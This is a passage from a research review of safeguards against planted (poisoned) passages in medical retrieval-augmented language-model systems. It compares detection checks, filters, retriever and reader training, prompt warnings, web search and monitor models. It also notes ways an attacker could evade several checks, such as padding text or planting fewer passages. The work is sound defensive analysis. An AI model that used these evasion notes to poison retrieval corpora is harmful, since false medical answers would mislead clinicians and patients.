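*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Biomedical NLP* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a combined attack. It paired three retrievers (BM25, Contriever and MedCPT) with one medical reader, MedLLaMA-13B, and two general ones, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. But the retrievers searched labelled training examples, such as sentences marked for whether they describe a drug's side effect, and the false information consisted of wrong labels on 20%, 80% or all of the examples.

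Wrong labels test whether the reader model copies a mistake, but not whether a false entry can outrank true ones, because the retriever matches only the sentence, which stays the same. Li and colleagues found that models generally performed poorly with mislabelled examples but handled them adequately on some datasets, including one about side effects.

On that dataset, with correct labels, all three readers scored three to five points of F1 higher with Contriever than with MedCPT. The gap was about as large for the medical reader as for the general ones, so at least on this task, the medical reader gained nothing extra from a medical retriever in ordinary use. There is still no published test of how MedCPT paired with a medical model handles planted passages.

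## Which safeguards work for medical systems?

Several safeguards catch or weaken planted passages, but no published test appears to show that any of them protects a fully medical system against an attacker who knows the safeguard is there. Most were tested only with general-purpose components. The main exception is a check on the corpus that takes very little compute, which worked well with Contriever but failed with MedCPT.

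### Checking the length of an embedding

An operator can calculate the length of every embedding in advance (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and flag any passage whose embedding is unusually long or short. Xian and colleagues found that this check caught over 95% of planted passages with Contriever but under 50% with MedCPT and SPECTER. They suggest that Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings, so planted passages stand out if they are longer or shorter than genuine ones. They didn't see this pattern with MedCPT.

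Text length may not fully explain why the check works. A licensing question with the added text is about 210 tokens long, close to the textbook passage average of 182, yet the check worked in every case with Contriever. If length matters, an attacker could evade the check by padding or trimming the passage.

The failure with MedCPT probably has little to do with medicine. The check also failed with SPECTER, which covers science in general, and it can't work with the many general retrievers that scale every embedding to the same length.

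### Measuring distance from genuine passages

Xian and colleagues propose a check that does work with MedCPT. It starts with an anchor set, a collection of documents that the operator knows to be clean and that relate to the questions needing protection. For a new passage with embedding $x$, it calculates a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $x$ is from the anchors while allowing for how much they vary in each direction:

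$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma_\beta^{-1}\,(x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)\,S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\mu$ is the average anchor embedding, $S$ is the covariance matrix (which records how the anchors vary), $d$ is the number of entries in an embedding, $\mathrm{Tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose the anchors have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With $\beta = 0$, a passage 10 units from the average scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 100 if it lies in the second, where genuine passages are almost never that far from the average. Both passages would have the same score under straight-line distance.

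The $\beta$ term, called shrinkage, ensures that $S$ has an inverse. Embeddings have hundreds of entries, so a modest anchor set may not vary at all in some directions, and without shrinkage $S$ would then have no inverse. But too much shrinkage hides the useful differences. In the example, $\beta = 0.2$ changes the two scores to about 1.1 and 9.2. In Xian and colleagues' tests, detection fell from 99% at $\beta = 0.001$ to between 95% and 98% at $\beta = 0.2$.

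The check flags any passage that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchors' scores. It caught more than 98% of the passages that Xian and colleagues planted, including when the retriever was MedCPT, and more than 95% of passages from the PoisonedRAG attack.

It is less clear what the check detects. Xian and colleagues argue that planted passages stay close to the question while genuine ones are nearly at right angles to it, but with MedCPT the genuine passages were only 41° to 53° from the question. The check may simply be detecting text that begins with a question, which few abstracts or textbook passages do.

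If so, it could miss a false abstract written in the normal style. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* warns that checks based only on embeddings can confuse planted passages with relevant genuine ones, because both have embeddings close to the question's. Xian and colleagues didn't test their check against an attacker who knew about it and wrote passages to get past it.

### The cost of false alarms

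By design, the threshold flags about 5% of genuine documents that resemble the anchors. If applied to all 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, it would flag about 1.2 million genuine ones. If an attacker had planted 1,000 passages and the check caught 980, only about one in 1,200 flagged documents would be planted. Nobody could review them all by hand, and deleting them would remove a lot of real evidence.

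The true number could be higher, because abstracts on unrelated topics may also lie far from the anchors. An operator could instead check only the passages retrieved for each question. MedRAG retrieves 32 by default, so this would remove one or two genuine passages per question. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms. Xian and colleagues' plots show a wide gap between clean and planted passages, but Xian and colleagues report no detection rates for a stricter threshold.

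The anchor set is another drawback because it requires clean documents for each question to be protected, so the operator has to predict what doctors will ask. This is feasible for a hospital tool that covers a few dozen procedures, but much harder for a general medical assistant.

### Filters that compare planted passages with one another

Many newer defences for general systems look for several planted passages that resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that in 896 of 900 cases, planted passages were closer to one another than to genuine ones. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes a filter that cut the attack success rate to as low as 5% when the attacker knew about the filter. Even with ten false passages for every genuine one, the filter reduced the success rate of attacks on general-knowledge questions from 99% to 18%.

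An attacker can weaken these filters by planting fewer passages. *CleanBase* (2026), which describes one such filter, reports that it no longer helped when the attacker planted at most two passages per question. Xian and colleagues needed only one planted passage per question to reach MedCPT's top two results most of the time.

A filter that looks for outliers is better suited to a lone planted passage. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes one that kept attack success low even when attackers knew how the whole system worked. It depends on most retrieved passages being genuine and on the attacker being unable to query the encoder used to compare them. The two approaches might work well together, since an attacker who plants more passages to get past the outlier filter would be easier to stop with the other approach. Nobody appears to have tested the combination with MedCPT.

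### Filters against planted X-rays

Yang and colleagues tested seven filters against their attack on chest X-ray retrieval, using the general-purpose retriever CLIP. The table shows how often a planted entry still ranked first or in the top five.

| Filter | What it removes | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.6% | 75.9% |
| Image clustering | Groups of very similar images, and outliers | 30.9% | 72.9% |
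| Text clustering | Repetitive reports, and outliers | 33.3% | 75.9% |
| Image–text consistency | Entries whose image and report don't match | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity | Reports with unusual wording | 30.7% | 74.1% |
| Anomaly detection | Results unlike the other top results | 29.6% | 74.1% |
| High-score limit | Results suspiciously similar to the query | 25.2% | 70.4% |
| Low-score limit | Results not similar enough to the query | 32.6% | 73.2% |

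Most of the filters had almost no effect. The planted images look typical because they are near the centres of groups of genuine X-rays, and the false reports are fluent.

The image–text check did best on the top five results, with a fall of 18 points, but a system that uses only the top result would gain less than three points from it. A medical image–text model might detect more mismatches between an X-ray and a false report, so specialised components could plausibly help the defender here, but the test didn't include one. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many genuine entries each filter removed.

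Human review may not catch the false reports that other safeguards miss. Yang and colleagues asked two PhD candidates in medicine to find the false reports among 200 texts. When two were false, the average F1 score was 0.087, the score a reviewer would get by flagging 21 texts and catching one of the two false reports. When 20 were false, the average rose to 0.49. The reviewers apparently saw only the text, so a radiologist who could also see the X-rays might do better.

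### Training a retriever on false passages

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, trained a small general-purpose retriever to tell correct passages from incorrect ones on the same topic, which MedCPT had not been trained to do. They had a language model rewrite genuine passages to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They then trained the retriever to score each genuine passage at least 0.2 higher in cosine similarity than its false version.

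This helped, but attacks still succeeded 7.2% of the time when 10% of the examples from a general-knowledge question set were poisoned. At the same level, no attacks succeeded against BM25, which had no special training. The false passages were evidently weak, since other attacks have easily fooled BM25 by copying the question. Kumar and colleagues didn't test PoisonedRAG, but they name testing it as the most important next step.

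Another safeguard filters passages at the answering stage. The system answers once with all five retrieved passages, then again with each passage left out in turn. A passage is suspicious if removing it changes the answer or raises the model's confidence, and the filter drops the most suspicious one. This cut attack success to zero in every completed test on the general-knowledge questions, but it takes six runs of the language model instead of one.

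The filter would probably do worse against several planted passages that agree. Removing any one of them might not change the answer, while removing the only genuine passage might, so the filter could drop the genuine passage.

The results for medicine are more limited. Kumar and colleagues found that a trained classifier can use patterns in the filter's two signals to recognise false passages on NFCorpus, a medical collection. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the filter protects a medical system.

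*Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) describes the most similar training for a biomedical retriever. GPT-5 wrote passages that share a query's topic and wording but are irrelevant or contradictory, and the retriever was trained with them as examples of what not to retrieve. The training was meant to improve search rather than resist attacks, but a retriever trained this way would be a good one to test against planted passages.

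### Bringing in evidence from outside the poisoned results

Genuine passages protect a language model mainly when they contradict the planted one, so a system could deliberately search for contradictions. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for abstracts that support or refute a sentence from an answer. To find refutations, it retrieves 1,000 abstracts with BM25, keeps sentences that contain one of 23 clinical negation patterns, such as "no evidence of", and uses a language model to pick out those that contradict the answer's sentence.

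On SciFact, BM25 with the negation filter scored 0.750 for finding contradictions, on a measure where 1 means that the right document always comes first. The team's more complex methods based on dense retrieval scored 0.023, which they attribute to embeddings that barely distinguish a claim from its negation. Some of the difference may come from the filter rather than the retriever.

Sahoo and colleagues planted no false passages. Their method could recover a true abstract that a planted one had pushed out of the results. But it would miss a true abstract that contradicts the answer without using a negation, for example by giving a different dose. The method could also return a planted passage as evidence against a correct answer.

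Another approach is to rank documents by accuracy as well as topic. *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG* (2025) describes a system that generates a reference text from sources it treats as reliable and favours documents that agree with that text. The system did well on tests involving ordinary health misinformation, but it offers little protection if an attacker has already got a false article into one of those sources.

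### Warning the reader

The simplest safeguard at the answering stage is a warning in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues warned three general-purpose models that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading, and told them to ignore anything that conflicted with the case or accepted medical knowledge. The table shows percentages without and with the warning on 600 MedMisBench questions.

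| Model | Misled rate, one false sentence | Accuracy, one false sentence | Accuracy, full set of sentences | Accuracy, no added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3 → 48.3 | 30.7 → 38.3 | 82.7 → 86.2 | 85.3 → 81.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0 → 28.5 | 49.3 → 52.3 | 82.5 → 86.5 | 77.3 → 76.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 → 57.4 | 28.5 → 35.3 | 48.0 → 54.0 | 47.7 → 49.7 |

The warning lowered misled rates by 10.1 to 14.0 points, but accuracy rose by only three to eight points. The two sets of figures don't fully agree. If Gemini answered 81.5% of questions correctly and then got 48.3% of those wrong, its accuracy should still have been at least 42%, but the reported figure is 38.3%. Claude's figures have the same problem. The benefit may therefore be smaller than the drop in misled rates.

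A warning could also make a model ignore good evidence. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since all three models became more accurate with the full set, which includes one true sentence. But a real system often retrieves passages because the model's knowledge is out of date, and a model given this warning to prefer accepted knowledge might follow an old guideline instead of a new one.

Zhou and colleagues didn't try the warning with MedGemma. The best evidence on a medical model comes from Mo and colleagues, whose sceptical prompt barely helped HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. Warnings are easy enough to add that they are worth using anyway, but even in the best result above, more than a quarter of correct answers were lost to one false sentence.

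### Letting the model search the web

Zhou and colleagues also let two Gemini models search the web, open pages and check whether the sources supported their answers. They tested this only on the 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set in the benchmark. With one false sentence in the prompt, the misled rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 78.3% to 40.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

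Search had a far larger effect than the warning, but the samples are tiny because the models could answer few of these questions in the first place. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 22 of 27 correct answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. Flash-Lite lost 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. The improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is very uncertain.

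The models may have found the benchmark's answers online, but this probably wasn't common, since accuracy without any false text rose by only about four points for each model. It is harder to tell whether the search or the instruction to check sources helped, because Zhou and colleagues introduced both together.

The false sentences in this test appeared only in the prompt, so no web pages repeated them. An attacker who can plant text in a corpus may also be able to publish it online, as happened in the bixonimania hoax. Search is therefore a useful check mainly when it reaches sources the attacker couldn't write to. With the full set of sentences, Flash-Lite's misled rate fell only from 34.8% to 33.3%, so a weaker model may not make good use of search results. The test included no medical models.

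### Using a second model to check answers

A second model could also look for signs that false text has influenced an answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this using GPT-4.1 mini as a monitor. It caught 78% of misled answers and falsely flagged 5% of the others when given an open model's full reasoning and guidance on what to look for. It caught at most 32% of misled answers when given only the final answer.

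Even with the better result, the monitor would raise many false alarms. If planted passages misled the model in 10 of every 1,000 answers, the monitor would catch about eight of those answers and wrongly flag about 50 others.

Medical models may have an advantage here because many are open-weight, so a hospital that runs one can read everything it writes, including any reasoning before its answer. This advantage applies only to models that reason at length before they answer, such as HuatuoGPT-o1. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested only general-purpose models.

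### Training medical readers to resist false passages

Developers have started to train medical models to resist false passages. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model to ignore irrelevant reference material, tell similar medical concepts apart and flag incorrect information. This is the right kind of training, but no published work appears to report how much it lowers a medical model's misled rate. Measuring that would require comparing the model before and after the training.

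Other recent training could conflict with this goal because it teaches models to stay faithful to the evidence they are given. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes rewarding a model when that evidence supports its answer, and reports fewer unsupported statements on medical and legal tasks. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes training a medical model using a second model, which judges whether retrieved text supports each sentence the first one writes.

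Training a model to agree with the retrieved evidence should reduce invented claims when the passages are genuine. But a planted passage fully supports the false answer, so a reward based only on agreement would treat that answer as a success. Such training could therefore make planted passages more effective, unless the examples also include false evidence that the model has to reject.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) trains a model on general questions to answer from sound evidence when it is mixed with wrong summaries, outdated facts, passages about similarly named things and hidden instructions. The same design would fit medical questions.

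The examples would need careful checking, however. An audit of the general version after training found that the program that built its examples could replace trusted evidence with a sentence that didn't support the answer. In a medical version, that error could teach the model to trust the wrong passage, and catching it would take someone with clinical knowledge.
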